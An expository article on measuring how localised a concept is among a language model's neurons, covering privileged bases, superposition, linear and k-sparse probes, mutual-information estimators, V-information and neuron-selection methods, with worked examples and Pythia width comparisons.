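# Measuring how localised a concept is in a neural network: sparse probes, control tasks and network width

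## What it means for a concept to sit in a few neurons

A concept is any property of a neural network's input for which labelled examples exist, such as a text being in French, a verb being in the past tense or a passage being Python code. A concept is localised to the degree that a few neurons, rather than many together, carry information about it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, write that knowing where this information sits may help people control a model's output or reduce its number of parameters, and that it adds to scientific knowledge of the model.

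### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights learned in training, and many layers then apply a nonlinear function to each number in the result. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations.

Language models of the transformer type split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers treat each token separately, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, credit them with most of the work of extracting features from the text. Leaving aside a normalisation step, an MLP layer does the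 following to the residual stream vector r of one token:

- It computes z = A r + b, where the matrix A and the vector b come from training.
- It applies a nonlinear function σ to each element of z separately, which gives a = σ(z).
- It multiplies a by a second trained matrix C and adds the product to r.

The elements of a are the layer's neurons. Here, as in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, "neuron" means only an element of the activations just after the elementwise nonlinearity, and the elements of any other vector are called dimensions. Other authors use "neuron" more loosely. For example, Antverg and Belinkov write of the 768 "neurons" in the word representations of BERT, an older language model, which would be called dimensions here. A layer's width, d, is the number of neurons or dimensions it has.

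Widths vary a good deal even within one family of models. Stella Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia family, described in *Pythia* (2023), so that researchers could compare models of many sizes with the same architecture and the same order of training data. Pythia 70M, with 70 million parameters, has 12,288 neurons in 6 layers (2,048 per layer) and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Pythia 6.9B, with 6.9 billion parameters, has 524,288 neurons in 32 layers (16,384 per layer) and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

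### Why single neurons can be meaningful units

All dimensions of the residual stream are arithmetically interchangeable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment about word embeddings that applies directly to the residual stream. Suppose we multiply the residual stream vector r by any invertible matrix M throughout the network. To compensate, we change the weights A that read from the stream to A M⁻¹, and the weights C that write to it to M C. The network still computes the same outputs (normalisation aside), but each dimension of its residual stream now holds a different mixture. A finding that dimension 17 encodes French would therefore describe one of infinitely many equivalent versions of the network.

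The elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. Take the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (Pythia uses the GELU, a similar but smooth function), and let z = (1, −1). Applying the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that vector by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). In the opposite order, rotating z by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot cancel out a rotation of the neurons. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Such a basis also makes training somewhat more likely to put separate concepts on separate neurons, since two concepts on one neuron pass through the same nonlinearity and interfere with each other. A privileged basis does not guarantee that each concept will match a single neuron, but questions about single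 neurons make sense only if there is one.

Recent measurements suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of elements that preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other element is fixed at its average. The sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output dimensions, although a single matrix multiplication turns the neuron activations into the output. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap.

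The axes of the residual stream are slightly less arbitrary than the theory implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a 200-million-parameter transformer as just described, and its prediction error hardly changed. Yet in a typical layer of a model that size, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why this matters. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates back, plain gradient descent arrives at the same model as without the rotation, but Adam does not. These outliers are a side effect of training, and they do little to make residual dimensions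 comparable between networks. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied transformers up to the size of Pythia 70M and found that independently trained copies compute the same function in residual-stream bases that differ by an essentially random rotation.

### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. To probe for French, Gurnee and colleagues took 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. They ran each passage through the model and averaged each neuron's activation over the passage's tokens, which gave a labelled vector of d numbers, one per neuron. For a concept that belongs to a single word, such as past tense, the vector holds the activations at that word.

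A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant: s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + c. It predicts "French" when s is positive. Logistic regression, a common way to find the weights, converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data, examples not used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of weights can match its training labels partly by chance. The held-out score should be compared with a baseline, since only about 11% of the examples for each language are positive and a probe that always answers "not French" is right about 89% of the time.

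A multilayer probe has its own layer of nonlinear units between the activations and the output. It can therefore detect concepts that no weighted sum of the activations reveals, but it may also compute those concepts itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of a "probe" that applies GPT-3 to the bare tokens, which could detect almost anything whether or not the probed network represented it. Linear probes have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a network has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", each with an activation of 0 or 1. A linear probe that adds the two activations and sets its threshold at 1.5 detects red triangles perfectly, although the network has no unit for them.

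Whether a concept looks nonlinear can also depend on how the researcher labels it. Researchers studying a network trained to predict Othello moves could at first recover the state of the board only with nonlinear probes. Later work found that linear probes also worked when pieces were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

### Readable, concentrated, used

A good held-out score shows that a probe can read the concept from the layer, but not how many neurons the probe needs or whether the rest of the network uses those neurons.

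*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) distinguishes extrinsic probing, which tests whether a property can be predicted from a representation at all, from intrinsic probing, which examines how the property is distributed across the representation's dimensions. In BERT, two dimensions largely separated the English past tense from the present, and across 36 languages an average of 35 out of 768 dimensions gave a reasonable amount of the available information about grammatical properties.

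A concept can be highly readable even when its concentration is very low. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark a statement as false and found none that did this well. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. These performed poorly for small k and kept improving until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe had picked up a general response to unexpected completions rather than falsehood.

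Only interventions on the network can establish whether the model uses the neurons that encode a concept. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons that encode a property only partly overlap with those the model uses for it. Gurnee and colleagues located single neurons that tracked a person's gender or occupation, but switching one off had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. The fact may already have been available from an earlier layer, or other neurons may have duplicated it.

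### Localised concepts, shared neurons and superposition

A concept is localised if a probe can read it from a few neurons, and distributed if reading it takes many neurons together. A neuron is monosemantic if it activates for exactly one concept, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. A feature is any property that the network represents, labelled or not. Superposition is a property of a whole layer, and means that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. People confuse these descriptions because they often apply together, but small examples show that they are distinct.

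Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French" (f) and "code" (p), each 0 or 1. The first neuron's activation is 1 + f + p, and the second's is 1 + f − p.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 |
| French only | 2 | 2 |
| code only | 2 | 0 |
| code with French comments | 3 | 1 |

Neuron 1 has the value 2 both for French prose and for code without French. Neuron 2 has the value 1 both for code with French comments and for text that is neither French nor code. Neither neuron identifies French on its own, but half their sum, minus 1, gives f exactly. The concept is distributed and both neurons are polysemantic. There is no superposition, because the two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, with their axes rotated relative to the neurons. In a randomly rotated basis with d dimensions, a feature contributes roughly 1/√d of its magnitude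 to each dimension, so the contribution shrinks as d grows, from 4.4% in the residual stream of Pythia 70M to 1.6% in that of Pythia 6.9B.

Suppose that a layer has 100 neurons, and that each responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Gurnee and colleagues use this case to show that superposition does not require distributed features. The layer is in superposition because it represents 200 features with 100 neurons, and every neuron is polysemantic, but only one neuron responds to each feature. Later layers can distinguish the two meanings because the residual stream also encodes the type of text. A probe can detect a Python feature from one neuron if the negative examples contain no romance novels. Otherwise, it also needs a neuron that distinguishes code from fiction.

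Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. In the simplest arrangement that Elhage and colleagues observed in their toy models, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). When x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, both readings are right. When x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the network underestimates the first feature and misses the second. If each feature is independently present in one input out of a hundred, both are present in only one out of ten thousand, so the network can represent twice as many features with few of these errors.

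In a Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each activate for the phrase "social security" and also for many unrelated phrases. Each neuron alone is a poor detector, but the sum of the three separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. A concept may also need several neurons because it combines simpler concepts. "Living female soccer player" might take three neurons because the network represents being alive, being female and playing soccer separately.

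Polysemantic neurons are something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation for them. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* urges researchers to keep the two distinct. Its author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, and has no demonstrated example from those networks of polysemanticity without superposition.

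Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, in an essay that Zvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his figure as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, whereas in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The estimate does depend heavily on the definition. For example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts counts as polysemantic if these are treated as separate concepts,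 but not if both are described as pointed shapes. Measurements of localisation partly avoid this problem because the labelled examples fix the concept in advance.

### The same five neurons in two widths

"A few neurons" is still vague, which matters when comparing layers of different widths. Gurnee and colleagues call a distributed representation fairly sparse if it uses 2 to 5 neurons and fairly dense if it uses 10 to 20% of the layer, so their scale mixes a count with a percentage. A concept spread over 300 neurons takes up 15% of a layer in Pythia 70M but less than 2% of a layer in Pythia 6.9B.

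Suppose a probe with five neurons recognises past-tense verbs equally well in two models, one with 2,048 neurons in the probed layer and the other with 16,384. The concept is equally localised in both if we count neurons. But five neurons are 0.24% of the smaller layer and 0.03% of the larger one, so the concept looks eight times as concentrated in the larger model if we measure by share of the layer.

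The scores don't yet support either reading, because a search procedure picked those five neurons for how well they fit the labels, and it had eight times as many candidates in the larger model. Suppose we replace the labels with coin tosses, one for each word in the vocabulary, so that a word keeps the same arbitrary label wherever it occurs. The labels now mean nothing, but the search will still return the five neurons that best match them, and a wider layer gives it more chances to find a match. If the coin-toss labels scored nearly as well as past tense, the past-tense score would mostly be due to the search and the probe. The two models could then get equal scores despite a real difference between them, or different scores only because one is wider.

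## Mutual information between neurons and a concept

Accuracy has a floor that depends on how common the concept is. For example, always answering "not French" gives 89% accuracy. Mutual information instead measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the concept, so it is zero when the two are unrelated, however common the concept is.

### Entropy and information in bits

The entropy of a concept Y is the uncertainty about its label before anyone looks at the network:

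H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and the result is in bits. A concept present in half of all texts has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If 11% of texts are French, the entropy of "French" is about 0.50 bits, because guessing "not French" is right 89% of the time.

The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know a neuron's activation A. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

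I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are French, and a neuron fires for 400 of the French texts and 100 of the others. When it fires, the text is French with probability 0.8, which leaves an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. When it does not fire, the probability is 0.2 and the entropy is also 0.72 bits. The entropy before observing the neuron is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The neuron therefore removes only 28% of the uncertainty about whether a text is French, even though guessing from it is correct for 80% of texts.

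A neuron cannot carry more information about a concept than the concept's entropy, H(Y), so researchers often divide the information by H(Y) to get a score between 0 and 1. If the same neuron still fires for 80% of French texts and 20% of others, but only 11% of texts are French, its information falls from 0.28 to 0.11 bits, while the normalised score falls only from 0.28 to 0.23. Because the normalised score still depends somewhat on the concept's frequency, a fair comparison of two networks should use the same examples for both.

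### Estimating information from continuous activations

Neuron activations are continuous. Mutual information can be estimated by sorting them into bins and counting the labels in each bin, but the result depends on the bin size. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on artificial data for which he could calculate the true mutual information. Small bins overestimated it. With one example per bin, the estimate equals the full entropy of the label regardless of the data. Large bins underestimated it. With 10,000 examples, the best size was about 100 examples per bin for one distribution and about 600 for another, and simple statistics of the data did not predict the best size.

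Ross's alternative uses the distances between examples. For each of the N examples, it does the following:

- It counts the examples with the same label, N_y.
- Among those, it finds the k-th closest in activation, where k is a small number such as 3.
- It counts how many examples with any label lie within that distance, m.
- It computes ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for very small numbers.

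The average over all examples estimates the mutual information in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For example, k might be 3 and the dataset might contain 1,000 texts, half of them French. If a neuron separates the languages perfectly, each French text's three closest French neighbours are also its three closest neighbours overall. Then m is 3, the last two terms cancel, and the estimate is ψ(1000) − ψ(500) = 0.69, or 1 bit. If the neuron is unrelated to French, only about half of the neighbours are French, so m is typically around 6 and the average is close to zero.

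Ties between activations cause problems for this method. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 for many inputs, so the distance from an example to its k-th neighbour is often zero. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* by counting all examples with the identical value when this happens, instead of stopping at k. When there are no ties, their estimator gives essentially the same results as Ross's for a labelled concept and one neuron.

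Neither method extends to a whole layer. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) reports that the bias of a closely related estimator shrinks with the number of examples n roughly as n^(−1/D), where D is the total number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the bias takes 4 times as many examples when D is 2, but about a million billion times as many when D is 50.

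### Concepts in a middle range of activation

A simpler score would be the difference between a neuron's mean activation on French texts and on other texts, but mutual information detects any kind of relationship. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2 for science news, and is equally likely to be 1 or 3 for other news. The mean is 2 in both groups, so the difference of means is zero. Logistic regression on this neuron alone also fails, because its best weight is zero. Yet the activation determines the label, so if half of the articles are science news, the mutual information is 1 bit.

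Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found a less extreme version of this in Llama 3.2 3B, using news articles from four categories. Dimension 1525 of the model's hidden state took middling values for science and technology articles. Those near the top of that range bordered on business, such as a story about pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots, and those near the bottom bordered on sport and world news. The categories separated this well only in the dimensions with the strongest activations. They overlapped much more in lower-ranked dimensions, as they did in the early layers of GPT-2.

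### Redundancy and synergy

Scores for single neurons do not add up to a score for the group. For four pairs of neurons, the table gives the information, in bits, about whether a text is French when half of the texts are French.

| Pair | Neuron 1 alone | Neuron 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Independent errors | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Rotated features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
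| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If two neurons are exact copies, each firing for 80% of French texts and 20% of others, the second adds no information about whether a text is French. This is the simplest case of redundancy. If the two neurons instead make their mistakes independently, the second adds 0.18 bits, although its individual score is the same. A list of the neurons with the highest individual scores may therefore consist largely of duplicates.

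The rotated pair is the earlier example with activations 1 + f + p and 1 + f − p, where French and code each appear in half of the texts. For half of the texts, the first neuron's activation is enough to tell whether French is present, and for the other half, the second neuron's activation is enough.

In the XOR pair, each neuron fires for a random half of the texts, and a text is French if exactly one of them fires. Neither neuron alone gives any information about whether a text is French, but together they identify French perfectly. Ranking neurons individually cannot detect this synergy. Searching all pairs would, but that means checking about 2.1 million pairs in a layer of Pythia 70M and 134 million in a layer of Pythia 6.9B.

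Adding the two individual scores and subtracting the joint one gives redundancy minus synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains. The result is 0.28 for the copies, −1 for the XOR pair and zero for the rotated pair. Because a pair of neurons can have both redundancy and synergy, the zero could mean that the rotated pair has neither or has equal amounts of both.

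In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information that two neurons jointly carry about a concept into what only one neuron provides, what both provide and what only the combination provides. Ordinary mutual information does not determine these parts, according to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), so researchers must add a definition of at least one of them. Researchers agree on a few axioms for such a definition but have not settled on a single definition.

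*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) uses this kind of decomposition to measure how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information. This number is one for the identical copies and two for the XOR pair. The measure comes very close to what "localised" means, but the full decomposition has 4 terms for two neurons, 18 for three and 166 for four, so it is infeasible to compute for a layer of 2,048.

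### Why a whole layer holds as much as the text

Measuring the whole layer at once would take care of redundancy and synergy, but it raises a more basic problem. The data-processing inequality states that no function g can add information about a concept:

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

A layer's activations are a function of the text, so they cannot contain more information about French than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that they should not contain less either, assuming that no two texts produce the same activations. Under that assumption, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations, so it is also a function of them. It therefore cannot contain more information about French than they do, and the two amounts must be equal.

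The assumption is mild because activations are lists of real numbers, and two texts will almost never produce exactly the same list (Pimentel and colleagues ignore rounding). The argument doesn't depend on training or width, so the layers of Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B would all hold the same amount of information about French, as would the layers of a network with random weights.

Strictly speaking, the argument applies even to a single neuron if its activation is different for every text. Ross's estimator gives a more useful answer because it treats texts with similar activations as alike, so in effect it measures what a reader could learn without using arbitrarily fine differences.

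For a whole layer, researchers usually estimate mutual information with a probe. If the probe gives the correct label probability q, its loss on that example is −log₂ q. Apart from sampling error, the average loss on held-out data is at least as large as the true conditional entropy, so the label entropy H(Y) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the best available probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

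They applied this to parts of speech in eleven languages, using multilayer probes. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, the entropy of the part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and the fastText probe left 0.39. But BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

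If every BERT vector is unique, each one identifies its word, and the word determines the fastText vector. BERT must therefore contain at least as much information as fastText, and the Turkish result shows only that the probe could not extract it from the available data. Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on how easily information can be extracted, and that ease of extraction needs a rigorous definition.

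### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They start with the example of encrypted messages, which contain complete information about an opponent's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Their definition therefore specifies what the reader can compute.

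Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy H_V(Y|A) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when predicting Y from the activations. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss it can achieve without seeing them. The V-information is the improvement:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|A)

The family V must include predictors that ignore the activations, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

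When the probe family V is restricted, processing can create usable information. If V is logistic regression, the best probe on the XOR pair gives every text a probability of one half, so the V-information is 0 bits. If the next layer has a neuron that fires when exactly one of the pair fires, logistic regression can obtain 1 bit from that layer. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers.

V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the likely error depends on how rich the family of predictors is. For linear predictors of a continuous quantity, with limits on the norms of the weights and the activation vector, their error bound halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. The bound depends on the norm of the activation vector but not directly on its number of dimensions, although wider layers tend to have activation vectors with larger norms.

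The disadvantage is that the answer now depends on the family of predictors, and no choice of family is neutral. Pimentel and colleagues note that ease of extraction lacks a definition, with Xu and colleagues' work as a possible exception, and warn that it involves more than the number of layers in a probe. The best argument for linear probes is that they resemble how the network itself uses the activations, since its next step begins with weighted sums of them. To measure localisation, one can also limit how many neurons each predictor uses, as k-sparse probes do.

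### The Gaussian probe

Limiting the number of neurons leaves the problem of which ones to choose. BERT's 768 dimensions have 2⁷⁶⁸ possible subsets. Even a greedy search, which adds one dimension at a time, would have to train more than 37,000 probes to select 50 of them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that needs only one round of training for all subsets. For a property such as tense, it works as follows:

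1. For each value v of the property, such as past or present, collect the vectors of all training words with that value. Fit a multivariate Gaussian to them, with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, and record how common the value is, p(v). A weak prior keeps the covariance matrix usable when there are fewer words than dimensions.
2. To restrict the probe to a subset C of the dimensions, delete all other entries from μ_v and all other rows and columns from Σ_v. What remains is exactly the Gaussian for that subset, so there is no need to train again.
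3. Use Bayes' rule to turn the Gaussians into a prediction. The probability of v is proportional to p(v) times the density of the word's subvector h_C under the Gaussian for v.
4. On validation data, find the dimension that gives the correct values the highest log-probability. Then find the one that helps most in combination with it, and continue up to 50 dimensions.
5. On test data, subtract the average loss from the property's entropy. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is then divided by the entropy.

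For example, suppose that in one dimension past-tense verbs have a mean of 2 and present-tense verbs a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenses are equally common. A verb at 1.5 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the past-tense Gaussian, so the probe gives "past" a probability of 0.73. If the verb is in the past tense, the loss is 0.45 bits. Unlike a linear probe, this probe can also learn that one value of a concept occupies a narrow middle range while another spreads out on both sides, because each value has its own covariance.

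If the Gaussians fit badly, adding a dimension can reduce the estimated mutual information, even though it can never reduce the true value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report, for any set of dimensions, the highest estimate from that set or any of its subsets.

They compared fastText with the final layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. Averaged over all properties, two fastText dimensions gave 0.306 of the available information, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the difference shrank to 0.053. Roughly 10 dimensions were enough to encode a property in fastText, compared with 35 in BERT. In the Indic languages, however, BERT was more concentrated than fastText, even at two dimensions.

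The fastText and BERT vectors differ in width, which affects how to read this result. The paper gives 45,450 parameters for each fastText Gaussian. A Gaussian in d dimensions has d means and d(d + 1)/2 covariances, so the fastText vectors must have 300 dimensions. Ten dimensions are 3.3% of a fastText vector, and 35 are 4.6% of a BERT vector. BERT therefore needs 3.5 times as many dimensions as fastText, but only 1.4 times as large a share of the vector's width.

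The larger selection pool does not explain BERT's lower scores, because more candidates should help the search. But the difference might be partly due to the axes, which are dimensions rather than neurons.

The probe's main weakness is that it assumes the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledged that some dimensions do not, and found that their raw estimates declined after a certain number of dimensions. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem by testing probes on random subsets of BERT's dimensions, using 29 combinations of language and property. The Gaussian probe's mean normalised information was −0.15 for 10 dimensions, −3.97 for 100 and −1,067 for all 768.

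Mutual information can't be negative, but a lower bound on it can fall to any value if the probe is confidently wrong, because the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero. The Gaussian probe's accuracy remained high, often above that of the alternatives, so the problem was mainly its confidence. It also did well with small, greedily chosen subsets. The fastText result at two dimensions is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 35 for BERT, which might have been different with a better probe.

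Stańczak and colleagues proposed training one linear probe on many random subsets of dimensions, with the remaining dimensions set to zero, so that the same weights work for any subset. This probe avoids the collapse but still misses much of the information. For six of the properties, its more successful version recovered an average of 0.21 of the information from 50 random dimensions, while separate probes trained for each subset recovered 0.36. Different probes can therefore give considerably different bounds for the same activations. Neither bound measures how much the probe has memorised about individual words.

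### The mutual information gap

These methods produce a curve of information against the number of neurons. A concentration score instead summarises how the information is distributed across neurons in a single number. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced one such score, the mutual information gap, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. They worked with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list, and wanted each property of the image, such as position or lighting, to have its own number.

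For one concept, the gap is the difference between the two highest single-neuron scores, divided by the concept's entropy:

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H(Y)

Chen and colleagues average this gap over all the known properties. The gap is 1 if one neuron identifies the concept perfectly and no other neuron carries any information about it. If the best neuron has 0.28 bits of information about the concept, the runner-up has 0.05 and the concept's entropy is 1 bit, the gap is 0.23. The result depends on the estimator. For example, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates mutual information by sorting the values of each dimension into 20 bins, using 10,000 examples.

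Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest score from the highest for two reasons. If the features are rotated relative to the axes, several neurons will have fairly high scores, so the gap will be small. The gap also penalises duplicate neurons, which they consider unnecessary. Penalising duplicates suits their purpose but not the measurement of localisation. If a layer has two identical neurons that both detect French perfectly, a probe can read French from either one, yet the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for all four pairs in the table if no other neuron carries information about French, and it can be close to zero for a concept spread over thousands of neurons.

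A large gap does not show that the best neuron is monosemantic either. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, points out that the gap does not directly measure whether a dimension also carries information about other properties. The gap depends on layer width as well, because the runner-up is the best of 2,047 other neurons in a layer of Pythia 70M and the best of 16,383 in a layer of Pythia 6.9B.

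## Probes restricted to a few neurons

The number of neurons a probe needs is a more direct measure of localisation than the gap between the two best neurons. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1 it reads a single neuron, and with k = d it is an ordinary linear probe.

Once we know which k neurons to use, finding their weights is ordinary logistic regression. Choosing the neurons is harder, because how much one neuron helps depends on which others the probe uses. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all. Gurnee and colleagues describe several faster ways to choose the neurons. They then retrain a logistic regression on the chosen neurons each time.

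### Choosing the neurons

The fastest methods score each neuron separately and keep the k neurons with the highest scores:

- The difference of class means is a neuron's mean activation on positive examples minus its mean on negative ones, ignoring the sign.
- The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. Suppose neuron A averages 5 on French texts and 4 on others, with a standard deviation of 3, while neuron B averages 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neuron A has the larger difference of means, but neuron B separates the languages far better and has the higher F-statistic.
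- Mutual information ranking applies Ross's estimator to each neuron. It can favour a neuron that marks the concept with a middle range of activation, even though a linear probe cannot use such a neuron alone.

As with the XOR pair, none of these scores can detect a neuron that is useful only in combination. Suppose French (f) and code (p) each appear in half of all texts, independently. Neuron 1 has the activation f + p, neuron 2 has 0.9(f + p) and neuron 3 has p. The differences of means for French are 1, 0.9 and 0, so this score would select neurons 1 and 2 for a 2-sparse probe, even though they carry the same information. The best pair is neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 3 contains no information about French by itself, but subtracting it from neuron 1 removes p and leaves exactly f.

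L1 regularisation trains a probe on all the neurons in the layer together and adds a penalty to the loss, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). A neuron gets a weight of exactly zero unless using it lowers the loss by more than the penalty raises it. The k neurons with the largest absolute weights then go into the sparse probe. In the example, a small enough λ leaves non-zero weights on neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 2 gets a weight of zero because neuron 1 can make the same contribution to the probe's output with a smaller weight. Since these weights come from a probe with access to every neuron, the k neurons with the largest weights are not necessarily the best set for a probe that can use only k.

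Adaptive thresholding reduces this problem by removing neurons gradually:

1. Train a logistic regression on all the neurons, or on a preselected few hundred, with a penalty on both the absolute and the squared weights.
2. Keep only the neurons with the largest absolute weights, for example half of them.
3. Retrain on those neurons, and repeat until k remain.

Retraining matters when neurons duplicate each other. Two copies of a neuron might split a weight of 1 into 0.5 each, and both would then rank below a less useful neuron with a weight of 0.6. If one copy is removed, the retrained probe can give the other the full weight. The procedure also produces a probe at every size along the way, which is convenient for studying many values of k. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used a one-step version on an image classifier.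 Halfway through training the probe, they set all but the k largest weights to zero, then continued training the rest.

Optimal sparse probing finds the best set and proves that it is the best. It uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for examples that lie on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, with a penalty on the squared weights. A cutting-plane algorithm then searches the possible sets, in outline as follows:

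1. Train a probe on some set of k neurons and record its loss.
2. From this probe, derive a simple linear formula that gives a lower limit on the loss of every other set. This formula is a cut.
3. Use an integer-programming solver to find the set with the lowest loss that all the cuts so far allow.
4. Train a probe on that set, add its cut, and repeat.

The algorithm stops when the lowest loss it has found equals the lowest loss the cuts allow, since no other set of neurons can then do better. Antverg and Belinkov had pointed out that when a few selected neurons give a poor score, either the layer does not represent the concept in a few neurons or the ranking picked the wrong ones. A proof of optimality rules out the second explanation, but only for the loss on the training data, at one strength of the penalty, and among the neurons that the researcher gave the algorithm.

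### How much the method matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods, apart from adaptive thresholding, on over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. They measured F1 on held-out data, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each combination.

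| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 regularisation | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

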